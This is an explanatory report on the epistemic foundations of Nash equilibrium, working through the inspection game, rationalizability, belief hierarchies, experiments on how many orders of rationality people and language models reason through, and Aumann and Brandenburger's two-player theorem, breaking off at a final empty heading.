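# The epistemic foundations of Nash equilibrium: what players must believe, and what repeated play can do instead

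## Games, best responses and beliefs about beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of one strategy for each player in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash introduced it in 1950 in a one-page paper he wrote as a doctoral student at Princeton. Economists mostly neglected the idea for almost thirty years, as Giocoli recounts in *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), and then made it a foundation of their subject.

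In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. This definition does not explain why we should expect players to reach an equilibrium. Epistemic game theory, a research programme that took shape in the 1980s, approaches that question through the players' beliefs about one another. The definitions below largely follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015).

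In a two-player game in strategic form, each player has a finite set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every pair of choices. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making their own, whatever the actual timing. The payoffs measure preferences over gambles as well as sure outcomes, so a player who is unsure what the other will do ranks strategies by expected payoff.

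Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose a strategy, and Ann's payoff is u(a, b) when she chooses a and he chooses b. If Ann gives probability q(b) to each of Bob's strategies b, her expected payoff from a is the sum of q(b) · u(a, b) over all b. A best response to q is any strategy that maximizes this sum, and there may be more than one. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other.

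### The inspection game

Suppose Ann is an inspector and Bob is subject to a rule he would profit from breaking. Ann chooses whether to inspect, and Bob chooses whether to violate the rule or comply. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob violates | Bob complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | 1, −3 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann does not inspect** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann wastes effort if she inspects Bob when he complies, but an undetected violation is worse for her. Bob gains 1 if he gets away with a violation and loses 3 if Ann catches him. Games like this date back to work on arms-control treaties in the 1960s, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) lists later applications to tax inspection, auditing and environmental protection.

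No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If Ann inspects, Bob would rather comply. If he complies, she would rather not inspect. If she doesn't inspect, he would rather violate, and if he violates, she would rather inspect.

To find an equilibrium one has to allow mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to the definite choices (the "pure" strategies). Let p be the probability that Ann inspects and q the probability that Bob violates. Ann's expected payoffs are

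- from inspecting: q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1
- from not inspecting: q · (−3) + (1 − q) · 0 = −3q

These are equal when q = 1/5, and Ann does better to inspect when q is higher. Bob expects p · (−3) + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − 4p from violating and 0 from complying, so he is indifferent when p = 1/4 and prefers to violate when p is lower. Mixing requires indifference, because a player who did strictly better with one pure strategy would never play the other. One player cannot mix while the other makes a definite choice, because each definite choice has a single best response, and the cycle above starts again. In the only equilibrium, Ann inspects with probability 1/4 and Bob violates with probability 1/5. Ann's expected payoff is −0.6 and Bob's is 0.

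The same reasoning gives a general test. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that either player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other player's mixture. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove this in *Lecture 14*, and the proof requires that players rank gambles by expected payoff.

Each player's equilibrium probability comes from the other player's payoffs. If Bob's penalty rises from 3 to 7, his payoff from violating becomes 1 − 8p, so Ann's inspection rate falls to 1/8, while Bob still violates with probability 1/5. The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that, at equilibrium, harsher criminal penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. This holds only if the penalty does not affect the inspector's own payoffs. In a more general model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector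 collects the fine, and a larger fine also reduces violations.

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. His proof uses a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and moves probability towards the pure strategies that would give a player a higher payoff than their current mixture. In the inspection game, starting from p = q = 1/2, Ann's mixture has an expected payoff of −0.75, and inspecting would give her 0. The rule adds the difference, 0.75, to the weight on inspecting and rescales, which raises p from 0.5 to about 0.71. Any combination that the rule leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium, because no player could do better by switching to a pure strategy. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a combination exists. Nash used the rule only for the proof, not as an account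 of how people adjust.

### Two readings of a mixed strategy

On the older reading, Ann deliberately randomises. She might shuffle four cards, one of them marked, and inspect if she draws the marked one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established game theory as a field, defended mixing as a form of concealment, because an opponent cannot anticipate a choice that the chooser cannot predict herself. This is plausible for poker but less so for two people who want to coordinate, since each would gladly announce a choice in advance.

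Even where the players' interests conflict, Ann's own payoffs give her no reason to inspect with probability 1/4. That probability keeps Bob indifferent, but if he violates with probability 1/5, Ann gets −0.6 whether she always inspects, never inspects or draws cards. Osborne and Rubinstein add that a real tax authority is not indifferent between audit rates. It randomises to influence taxpayers, and it wants them to know the rate. Ann has no such motive in the game above, because Bob chooses without observing her rate.

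One attempt to repair this reading, *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, gives each player a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out that player's mixed strategy. Apart from exceptional cases, the original equilibrium is then close to an equilibrium of the enlarged game in which nearly everyone strictly prefers their own strategy to any alternative.

The other reading doesn't need the cards. Ann makes a definite choice, and 1/4 is the probability Bob assigns to her inspecting. A player's conjecture is their probability distribution over what the other player will do. The equilibrium of the inspection game is then a pair of conjectures. Bob gives probability 1/4 to inspection, Ann gives 1/5 to violation, and any choice that one player's conjecture gives positive probability is a best response to the other player's own conjecture. It now makes sense that Bob's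 payoffs determine the 1/4, because it is the probability of inspection at which his two options have the same expected payoff.

In 1973, John Harsanyi showed how a player's definite choices can look random to an opponent. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that the opponent cannot see. The player has a definite best choice in each mood, but the opponent can only assign probabilities to those choices. As the variations shrink, these probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium, for almost all such equilibria.

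Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, adopt the belief reading. Results of this kind need it because their premises concern what the players believe. Bob's belief that Ann best-responds limits which of her choices he can consider possible, but it gives Ann no reason to randomize. The belief reading yields a weaker prediction, however. As Osborne and Rubinstein object, an equilibrium in beliefs implies only that each player chooses some best response to the equilibrium conjecture. In the inspection game, both of Ann's strategies are best responses and so are both of Bob's, so all four outcomes are compatible with equilibrium.

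### Rationality, belief hierarchies and types

Here, a player is rational if they choose a best response to their conjecture. The conjecture need not be true or even sensible. If Bob is certain that Ann never inspects, it is rational for him to violate, even if she inspects every day.

Theorists disagree about whether to treat another person's choice as just another uncertain event. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has argued that games need no special concept of rationality, because other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, like the weather. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had rejected this view. According to Giocoli, they held that an opponent's choices come from a will that may be as rational as the player's own, and that no player should reduce those choices to subjective probabilities. Epistemic game theory adopts Stalnaker's view and accounts for the opponent's reasoning by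 letting players have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Ann's conjecture is her first-order belief. Her second-order belief concerns Bob's choice and his conjecture together, because separate probabilities for the two would not show whether she thinks he is rational. Suppose she thinks it 50 per cent likely that Bob violates and 50 per cent likely that he expects an inspection. She regards him as rational if she believes he violates only when he expects no inspection, but not if she believes he violates only when he expects one. Her third-order belief adds what Bob believes about her conjecture, and so on without end. The whole sequence is her belief hierarchy.

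Nobody could write down an infinite list of this kind, and Harsanyi's device for avoiding it, from 1967–68, is the type. A type is a label that stands for a whole hierarchy. The modeller gives each type a probability distribution over the other player's choices and types, and all the higher-order beliefs follow. (Aumann and Brandenburger's types also fix the player's own action and payoffs.)

Suppose that Ann has a single type and Bob has two, "wary" and "bold":

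- Ann gives probability 0.6 to Bob being wary and complying, and 0.4 to his being bold and violating.
- Wary Bob is certain that Ann inspects.
- Bold Bob gives probability 0.1 to her inspecting and 0.9 to her not inspecting.

Ann's conjecture therefore puts 0.4 on violation. Inspecting gives her 2 · 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and not inspecting gives −1.2, so it is rational for her to inspect. Wary Bob expects −3 from violating, so he rationally complies. Bold Bob expects 1 − 4 · 0.1 = 0.6 from violating, so he rationally violates.

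We can find the higher-order beliefs by following the labels. At the second order, Ann gives probability 0.6 to Bob complying and being certain of an inspection, and 0.4 to Bob violating and giving an inspection probability 0.1. Since Ann has only one type, each of Bob's types is certain of her conjecture. At the third order, Bob is certain that Ann gives probability 0.6 to his being certain of an inspection. We can derive every further order in the same way without adding anything to the description.

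Suppose Ann inspects, and Bob is wary and complies. Ann believes that Bob is rational, because both of the cases she considers possible involve a rational Bob. Bob believes that Ann is rational, because he expects her to inspect, which is her best response to a conjecture of 0.4. Their rationality is therefore mutual belief, meaning that each of them believes it, but it is not common belief, which would also require each to believe that the other believes it, and so on through every further level. The first of these further requirements fails because Ann gives probability 0.4 to Bob being bold, and bold Bob, though certain of her conjecture, gives probability 0.9 to her not inspecting, which would be irrational given that conjecture. Ann's conjecture, by contrast, is common belief, since no type of either player doubts it.

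"Belief" in this report means assigning probability 1. Much of the literature calls this "knowledge", and Aumann and Brandenburger state that by "know" they mean "ascribe probability 1 to". Assuming only probability 1 makes their theorems stronger, because whatever follows from probability 1 also follows from absolute certainty. This report uses "belief" because a player can assign probability 1 to something false, which ordinary English would not call knowledge.

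### Why play an equilibrium?

In the example just given, Ann inspects and Bob complies. Both are rational, but neither the outcome nor their conjectures form an equilibrium. Ann assigns probability 0.4 to violation and Bob assigns probability 1 to inspection, whereas equilibrium requires 1/5 and 1/4. Rational play differs from equilibrium in that the players' expectations need not be correct. Giocoli stresses that correct expectations are one of the two defining features of a Nash equilibrium, the other being that each player maximises. The definition assumes that expectations are correct without explaining how the players come to hold them, or why they would choose strategies that fit each other.

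Nash sketched two reasons why players might reach an equilibrium in the last section of his doctoral thesis, a section he left out of the 1951 article. Both have modern counterparts. The first concerns beliefs. In a two-player game, if both players are sure of the payoffs, each believes that the other best-responds, and each is right about the other's conjecture, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The second concerns adaptation. People who play a game many times and shift towards whatever has given them higher payoffs may settle into an equilibrium without reasoning about one another.

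## What common belief in best response implies by itself

If Ann's and Bob's rationality is common belief, their strategies must be rationalizable, which is a weaker requirement than equilibrium. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced rationalizability in 1984, by repeatedly discarding strategies that are not a best response to any conjecture about the other player's remaining strategies. In 1988, Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang proved that, in two-player games, the strategies left over are exactly those that a player can choose under common belief in rationality.

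### Deleting dominated strategies

A strategy, possibly a mixture, strictly dominates another if it gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other player does. To find the rationalizable strategies, we delete every strictly dominated strategy of either player, then repeat this in the smaller game until no strategy is dominated. Repetition is needed because a strategy that was not dominated at first may become so once the opponent's choices that made it worthwhile are gone.

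For example, suppose each player in the inspection game has one more option. Ann can check Bob's papers by post, which costs nearly as much as an inspection and uncovers a violation only after most of the damage is done. Bob can violate the rule and forge his papers, which fools a postal check but brings a heavier penalty if Ann inspects.

| | Bob violates | Bob complies | Bob violates and forges |
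|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | 1, −3 | −1, 0 | 1, −4 |
| **Ann does not inspect** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 | −3, 0.5 |
| **Ann checks by post** | −2, −3 | −0.8, 0 | −2, 0.5 |

Neither of Ann's old strategies alone dominates the postal check, because inspecting is worse than the check if Bob complies and doing nothing is worse if he violates. But a coin toss between the two does dominate it. The coin toss gives her −1 on average if he violates, with or without forged papers, and −0.5 if he complies, while the check gives −2 and −0.8. The check is therefore eliminated. All of Bob's strategies survive this round, since forging is his best response to a postal check. Without the check, plain violation dominates forging, because it gives him −3 rather than −4 if Ann inspects and 1 rather than 0.5 if she doesn't. Eliminating forging leaves the original inspection game, where the procedure stops because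 no remaining strategy is dominated.

Each round requires one more order of belief. Ann's rationality is enough to make her avoid the postal check. Bob's rationality alone does not stop him from forging, because he might think that Ann will send for his papers, so he must also believe that she is rational.

### Why the procedure works

The proof rests on the lemma that a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any conjecture. The easy direction is that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. If a mixture beats the postal check whatever Bob does, it also beats the check on average under any conjecture. At least one strategy in the mixture must then do better than the check under that conjecture, and Ann can play it without randomizing.

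For the other half, suppose that whatever conjecture Ann holds, some strategy does better than s. Now let Ann pick a mixture and an adversary pick a conjecture, with Ann winning the amount by which her mixture outperforms s. If she moves second, she can always win a positive amount. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that she can guarantee the same amount by moving first, so some single mixture beats s against everything Bob might do.

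Any strategy that Ann chooses under common belief in rationality survives every round of elimination. It is a best response to her conjecture, so it is not strictly dominated and survives the first round. Since she believes that Bob is rational, her conjecture gives probability only to strategies of his that also survive the first round. Her strategy is therefore a best response to a conjecture about the smaller game, and it survives the second round. Each further order of belief extends the argument by one round, and in a finite game elimination ends after finitely many rounds.

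Conversely, a player can choose any surviving strategy under common belief in rationality. By the lemma, each survivor is a best response to some conjecture about the other player's survivors. No deleted strategy does better against that conjecture, because whatever does best against it never becomes dominated. We can therefore build a model with one type for each surviving strategy. The type for a strategy of Ann's holds the conjecture that supports it, and believes that Bob plays each strategy in that conjecture only as the type created for that strategy. Every type then believes that the other player best-responds. Since the model contains no other types, this belief is common.

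According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is called the "fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory". It covers everything that common belief in rationality permits, but particular players may have beliefs that narrow the possibilities further. For example, Ann and Bob also satisfy the condition if they are both certain of the same pure equilibrium and this is common belief.

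With three or more players, the deletion procedure matches common belief in rationality only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. The encyclopedia gives an example in which Charles faces Ann, who goes up or down, and Bob, who goes left or right. Charles's strategy x pays 3 if Ann goes up, and z pays 3 if she goes down. His strategy y pays 2 if Ann goes up and Bob goes left, or if Ann goes down and Bob goes right. If Charles gives each of these two combinations probability one half, y pays 2 for certain, while x and z each pay 1.5 on average. If he treats Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, y is never best. Bernheim and Pearce required independence, so their definition excludes y, while the deletion procedure keeps it.

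### Myerson's game

*A one-person doxastic characterization of Nash strategies* (Perea 2007) compares rationalizability and equilibrium using a game from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook, in which the two give very different results. In the game, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column.

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **b** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

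Ann's best responses to d, e and f are a, b and c respectively, and Bob's best responses to a, b and c are f, e and d. Every strategy is a best response to one of the other player's strategies, so the procedure deletes nothing and all six strategies are rationalizable.

However, (b, e) is the only equilibrium, even if the players may mix. Strategy a is a best response for Ann only if she gives d a probability of at least 1/2, and c only if she gives f at least 1/2. Both could therefore be best responses only if d and f each had probability 1/2, but then b gives her 2 and the other two only 1.5. If Ann played a with positive probability in some equilibrium, she would have to expect d with positive probability, so d would have to be a best response for Bob. He would then have to expect c with positive probability, so a and c would both have to be best responses for Ann. This is impossible,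 so no equilibrium includes a. The same argument rules out c, d and f.

How, then, can Ann rationally choose a? Perea sets out a chain of beliefs that supports it:

1. Ann believes that Bob will choose d.
2. She believes that he will do so because he expects her to choose c.
3. She believes that he expects c because he thinks she expects f.
4. She believes that he thinks she expects f because, in his view, she thinks he expects her to choose a.
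5. At the next step she is again expecting d, and the chain repeats.

Every choice in the chain is a best response to the belief behind it, so Ann's beliefs satisfy common belief in rationality. But they may still be wrong. If Bob expects her to choose a, he chooses f, and she gets 0 instead of the 3 she expected. Choosing b would have guaranteed her at least 1.

In this chain, Ann expects d but thinks Bob believes she expects f. Common belief in rationality allows her to think he is mistaken about her, and to be mistaken about him herself, because it does not require beliefs about beliefs to be accurate.

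### The inspection game again

Common belief in rationality also excludes no strategy in the original inspection game. Ann may inspect because she is sure that Bob will violate. She may think he will violate because he is sure she won't inspect. She may think he is sure of this because he believes she expects him to comply, and that he believes this because he thinks she believes he expects an inspection. The same cycle that prevented an equilibrium in definite choices lets this chain of justifications continue forever, and the chain can start from any of the four strategies.

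Equilibrium does not narrow the choices in this game either, since all four strategies are Nash strategies, meaning best responses in some equilibrium. But it does fix both players' conjectures, whereas common belief in rationality allows Ann to give violation any probability from 0 to 1, and Bob to do the same for inspection. In Myerson's game, equilibrium also narrows the choices, because b and e are the only Nash strategies.

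### "For some" and "for all"

In *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, Hu and Kaneko (2026) argue that equilibrium is the faithful account of what rational players can work out about a one-shot game, and that rationalizability is the theory that needs special justification. Many economists hold the opposite view. Hu and Kaneko put the two theories in a common form, in which one set contains Ann's possible decisions and another contains Bob's, considering only pure strategies.

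- In Nash's theory, each strategy in Ann's set must be a best response to *all* the strategies in Bob's set, and the same holds for Bob.
- In the theory of rationalizability, each strategy in Ann's set need only be a best response to *some* strategy in Bob's set, and the same holds for Bob.

In Myerson's game, the only non-empty sets that pass the "for all" test are {b} for Ann and {e} for Bob. Every strategy passes the "for some" test. Strategy a passes because it is a best reply to d, even though it is a bad reply to e and f, which are also possible decisions for Bob under the theory.

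Hu and Kaneko object that this makes prediction arbitrary. Ann works out that Bob might choose any of three strategies, then predicts one of them without a reason. She supposes that Bob predicts her choice in the same way, so the arbitrariness recurs at every level of the hierarchy. They also object that an outside theorist treats all of Ann's rationalizable strategies as possible, but Ann does not treat Bob's that way. In their view, she fails to respect him as an independent decision-maker.

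They give their own example, a three-by-three game in which one cell gives each player 5 and is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. The remaining two rows and two columns form a game in which one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, with the same kind of cycle as the inspection game. In all other cells, each player loses 2. Every strategy is rationalizable, so a player may pass up the cell worth 5 because of a guess about what the other will do. Unlike Myerson's game, this example depends on the restriction to pure strategies. If the players can mix, the part with the cycle has its own equilibrium, and every strategy in the game is a Nash strategy.

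A defender of rationalizability can reply that a belief is permissible even if it is unexplained. On Stalnaker's view, described in the last section, Bob's choice is one more fact about an uncertain world. Rationality requires Ann to respond well to her beliefs, and to believe that Bob does the same, but it does not require her to derive those beliefs from the description of the game. She may have a hunch about Bob, or have met people like him. She already has one belief hierarchy, so she doesn't have to pick a prediction from a list. The word "some" appears because the theorist doesn't know which hierarchy she has.

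The "for all" test is also stricter than the usual standard of rational choice. Someone who is unsure what will happen normally chooses the option that does best on average, even if it isn't the best in every case. In the inspection game, neither of Ann's strategies is a best response to both of Bob's, so the test selects nothing in pure strategies. Hu and Kaneko accept that their criterion settles only some games, and think players in other games need extra help, such as social norms.

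The reply seems right about the theorem, which is a result about what common belief in rationality permits and is not meant to explain where beliefs come from. But the objection still counts against using rationalizability to guide the players. If Ann has no idea what Bob will do in Myerson's game, learning that all six strategies are rationalizable will not help her decide.

### How many orders of belief do people hold?

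Common belief in rationality involves infinitely many orders of belief, and several experiments have tried to find out how many of these orders people hold. It is hard to infer someone's reasoning from a single choice, because they can arrive at the equilibrium strategy by luck.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used four-player ring games to test what subjects believe about each other's rationality. Each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant strategy, so the deletion procedure works backwards from player 4 to player 1. Each subject played every position in two versions of the game that differed only in player 4's payoffs. In position 3, a subject's own payoffs were the same in both versions, so only a belief about player 4's rationality gave her a reason to change her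 choice. In position 2 she also needed a belief about player 3's beliefs, and in position 1 a belief of a still higher order.

Kneeland classified 93 per cent of the subjects as rational, 71 per cent as also believing that others are rational, 44 per cent as also holding second-order beliefs in rationality, and 22 per cent as also holding such beliefs to the third order or higher.

These figures depend on the assumption that subjects who reason only a few steps ignore changes to distant payoffs. A later experiment by Lim and Xiong cast doubt on it, because more than three-quarters of their subjects changed their choices between two *identical* ring games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, also warn that the choice of game can affect a subject's measured order enough to invalidate the measurement.

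A subject who stops after two steps may be unable to go further, or may doubt that the other subjects can. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, separated these explanations by matching people with computer players. They told the subjects that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant does the same, and believe that every participant knows the computers' aim. In a second condition, the subjects played against choices that other people had made when facing the computers. An earlier version of the study is a chapter of Fong's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Essays in Behavioral Economics and Game Theory* (2024).

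The 299 subjects, all students at National Taiwan University, played ring games and a two-person guessing game. In one version of the guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to half of the other player's number. A rational player never goes above 50. A rational player who believes that the other is rational never goes above 25, and the next two orders of rationality lower the limit to 13 and then 7. Repeated deletion eventually leaves only 1. Chen and colleagues assigned each subject the highest order consistent with their choices, and used the lower result if it differed between the two kinds of game.

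Over 97 per cent of subjects chose the dominant strategy in position 4 of the ring games, so nearly everyone could recognise one. Beliefs about the opponent clearly mattered in the guessing games, where 30 per cent of the 293 subjects in the final analysis reached the highest category, fourth order or above, against the computers, compared with 16 per cent against human choices. But even with the computers, about 70 per cent remained below the third order overall. Doubts about other people therefore explain part of the shortfall in earlier experiments, and much of the rest appears to be a limit on reasoning.

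Chen and colleagues also conclude that the depth of a person's reasoning is a fairly stable trait when the opponent is a computer, but their evidence for this is weaker. Thirty-eight per cent of subjects had the same level in both kinds of game, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The most capable subjects were more consistent. Of the 74 who reached the top level in the ring games, 52 reached it again in the guessing games.

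How much these limits matter depends on the game. Solving the ring game from player 1's position takes four orders of rationality, so most people will fail. In the inspection game and Myerson's game, the procedure deletes nothing, so a player with unlimited reasoning ability can exclude no more strategies than one who has never thought about the opponent's beliefs.

### Depth of reasoning in language models

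Researchers have run similar tests on language models, mostly with "level-k" reasoning. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule without thinking about the opponent, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Level-k reasoning is more specific than belief in rationality because it requires an assumption about what the level-0 player does.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separately examined a model's belief about its opponent, its evaluation of the options and its choice. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on two well-known games and on a new payoff matrix that the models could not have memorised. When the prompt specified the opponent's level, most of the models could best-respond to it, even when that level was high. When it did not, they usually stopped at level 3 or 4 in a number-guessing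 contest. Against humans, the models most often chose numbers matching levels 2 to 4, but against a copy of themselves all eight chose the equilibrium. Their shallow play therefore partly reflected a belief about the opponent, as it did for the human subjects.

In one of the games, best responses form a cycle, as in the inspection game, and the only equilibrium is mixed. Several models chose strategies that have positive probability in the equilibrium, but they kept choosing one or a few of them and did not match the equilibrium probabilities.

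A model's choice may also fail to follow from its beliefs, in which case a bad choice is not evidence of a bad belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of open-weight models' internal representations, reports broken links between observations, beliefs and actions, and beliefs that lose coherence over long interactions. Outside game theory, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, where models navigating simple worlds through text often represented the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it.

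Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, at reasoning depths of up to ten. In their games, each level leads to a different choice, so a model's choice reveals how deeply it reasoned. When the models were told how deeply the opponent reasons, they stayed accurate throughout this range, and their choices agreed with their written reasoning. Their errors usually came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than from miscalculating a best response. When the models received no description of the opponent and had to infer its level from 30 of its past moves, their accuracy dropped sharply, by amounts that varied from game to game.

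## The two-player theorem: when beliefs form a Nash equilibrium

Players can have common belief in rationality and still hold false beliefs about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the weakest conditions on players' beliefs under which their expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

### When players know each other's choices

Aumann and Brandenburger begin with a simpler case. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and correctly believes what the other will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Ann's choice is a best response to what she expects Bob to do, and her expectation is correct, so it is a best response to his actual choice. The same holds for Bob.

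For this observation to hold, Ann needs to know almost nothing about how Bob thinks. She doesn't need to know his payoffs, believe he is rational, or know whether he has foreseen her choice. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game between Rowena, who chooses a row, and Colin, who chooses a column.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

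Rowena has three types, one that chooses C and two that choose D. Colin has one type that chooses c and two that choose d. The next table gives the prior probability of each pair of types, which determines every type's beliefs.

| | Colin is c1 | Colin is d1 | Colin is d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena is C1** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Rowena is D1** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Rowena is D2** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

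Suppose Rowena is type D2 and Colin is type d2. Rowena gives probability 1/2 to each of d1 and d2. Both types choose d, so she is certain that Colin will choose d, and D is her best response. Colin gives probability 1/2 to each of D1 and D2, so he is certain that Rowena will choose D, and d is his best response. Both players are rational, and (D, d) is an equilibrium, though both would prefer (C, c).

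However, Rowena gives probability 1/2 to Colin being d1, which is irrational. It thinks C and D are equally likely, so it expects 1 from c and only 1/2 from d, yet it chooses d. Colin likewise gives probability 1/2 to Rowena being D1, which is irrational for the same reason. The players are in equilibrium even though each thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational, and neither knows that the other has predicted correctly.

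The inspection game has no equilibrium in definite choices, so if Ann and Bob make definite choices and are both rational, at least one of them must be unsure or mistaken about what the other will do. If they randomise deliberately, the observation applies to their mixtures, and each must know the other's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players, Theorem A, assumes that each player knows the other's conjecture rather than the other's choice. If the payoff functions, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutually believed, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

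Mutual belief in the conjectures means that both players assign probability 1 to the same pair of conjectures. Each player is automatically right about their own conjecture, so they can agree on the pair only if each is also right about the other's.

The proof starts from Bob's conjecture:

1. Take any strategy a to which Bob gives positive probability.
2. Bob gives probability 1 to Ann having the payoffs in the table, because the payoffs are mutual belief.
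3. He gives probability 1 to her being rational, because rationality is mutual belief.
4. He gives probability 1 to her holding a particular conjecture about him, and because the conjectures are mutual belief, this is the one she really holds.
5. An event with positive probability must overlap with events that have probability 1. Among the cases Bob considers possible, there is therefore one in which Ann chooses a, has these payoffs, is rational and holds this conjecture.
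6. In that case, a is a best response to her conjecture. Whether a strategy is a best response to a given conjecture depends only on the payoffs, so a is also a best response to the conjecture that Ann really holds.
7. The same argument, with the names exchanged, shows that every strategy to which Ann gives positive probability is a best response to Bob's conjecture.

Together, steps 6 and 7 meet the general test for a mixed equilibrium given earlier.

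The accuracy assumption in step 4 joins the two halves. Without it, Bob's conjecture would still contain only best responses to the conjecture he attributes to Ann, but Ann might hold a different one. Her actual conjecture and Bob's then need not form a Nash equilibrium.

In the inspection game, let q be the probability that Ann gives to a violation and p the probability that Bob gives to an inspection. Suppose q were above 1/5. Bob knows q and believes that Ann is rational, so he is certain that she will inspect, and p = 1. Ann knows p and believes that Bob is rational, so she is certain that he will comply. Then q = 0, which contradicts the assumption that q is above 1/5. If q were below 1/5, Bob would be certain that Ann won't inspect, and Ann would then be certain that he will violate. Then q = 1, which is again a contradiction. So q must be 1/5.

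A similar argument shows that p is exactly 1/4. If p were above 1/4, Ann would be certain that Bob complies, and if it were below, she would be certain that he violates. Neither is compatible with q = 1/5. The players don't need to calculate these numbers. With any other pair of conjectures, one of them would be wrong about the other's conjecture or doubt the other's rationality.

### What happens without each premise

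The conclusion can fail if we remove any one of the three premises, as the inspection game shows.

Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that Ann earns a bonus for every inspection, large enough to make inspecting her best choice whatever he does. He is certain that she will inspect, so he complies. Ann knows what he expects, so she is certain that he will comply and doesn't inspect. Bob knows that she expects him to comply, but he thinks she will inspect anyway, for the bonus. Each believes that the other is rational and is right about the other's conjecture. Their conjectures still don't form an equilibrium, because Bob expects Ann to inspect, which isn't her best choice when she expects him to comply.

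Now suppose they agree on the payoffs, but each doubts the other's rationality. Ann gives a violation a probability of 0.4, so she inspects. Bob knows her conjecture and knows that it makes inspecting her best choice, but he thinks she will probably fail to act on it. He gives inspection a probability of only 0.1, so he violates. Ann knows that he gives inspection a probability of 0.1, which makes violating his best choice, but she still gives compliance a probability of 0.6. Both players are in fact rational and know each other's conjectures, but the conjectures are again not an equilibrium, because neither player believes that the other is rational.

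Uncertainty about conjectures has the same effect. In the earlier example, where Bob is either wary or bold, all the other conditions hold when he is wary, but Ann is not certain which conjecture he has.

The proof uses only each player's belief that the other is rational, not whether either actually is. In the enlarged game from the last section, Ann might send for Bob's papers by post, which is never a best response. If Bob believes she is rational, he gives this strategy probability 0, and the conjectures can still be in equilibrium because her actual choice doesn't affect them.

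The premise about payoffs depends on whether the model assumes that players know their own payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger assume they do, since players know their own types, which include their payoffs. If Ann could be unsure of her own payoffs, Bob's belief that the table is correct would not be enough, because he might think that Ann believes in a different table. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, cite a 2010 result by Liu that second-order mutual belief in the game is enough, but mutual belief alone is not. Liu's premise seems to be stronger than Aumann and Brandenburger's because it doesn't assume that players know their own payoffs.

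### Beliefs in equilibrium, actions out of it

The theorem concerns what the players expect, and in the inspection game the equilibrium conjectures are compatible with all four outcomes. If a thousand inspectors each faced a different firm, and every pair satisfied the three premises, the theorem would still allow every inspector to inspect and every firm to violate. To expect inspections in about a quarter of the cases, an observer would need a further assumption connecting the conjectures to actual frequencies.

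In Myerson's game the theorem is more informative. The only possible conjectures are that Ann plays b and that Bob plays e, and each has a single best response. If the players are also rational, they must play the equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger say that a belief system describes what the players do and believe, without explaining their choices or recommending any. Some critics objected that a player whose type includes an action has no freedom to choose. Aumann and Brandenburger reply that the player can do whatever she wants, and the description includes whatever she does. If she had acted differently, the description would have been different.

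The premises are also not necessary for equilibrium, because players can reach one "by accident". Ann might arrive at 1/5 from national statistics on violations, and Bob at 1/4 from something a neighbour told him, with neither having any idea what the other thinks. Similarly, when Rowena is D2 and Colin is d2, their conjectures are in equilibrium, but neither is sure whether the other is rational or what the other expects.

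### How little common knowledge matters

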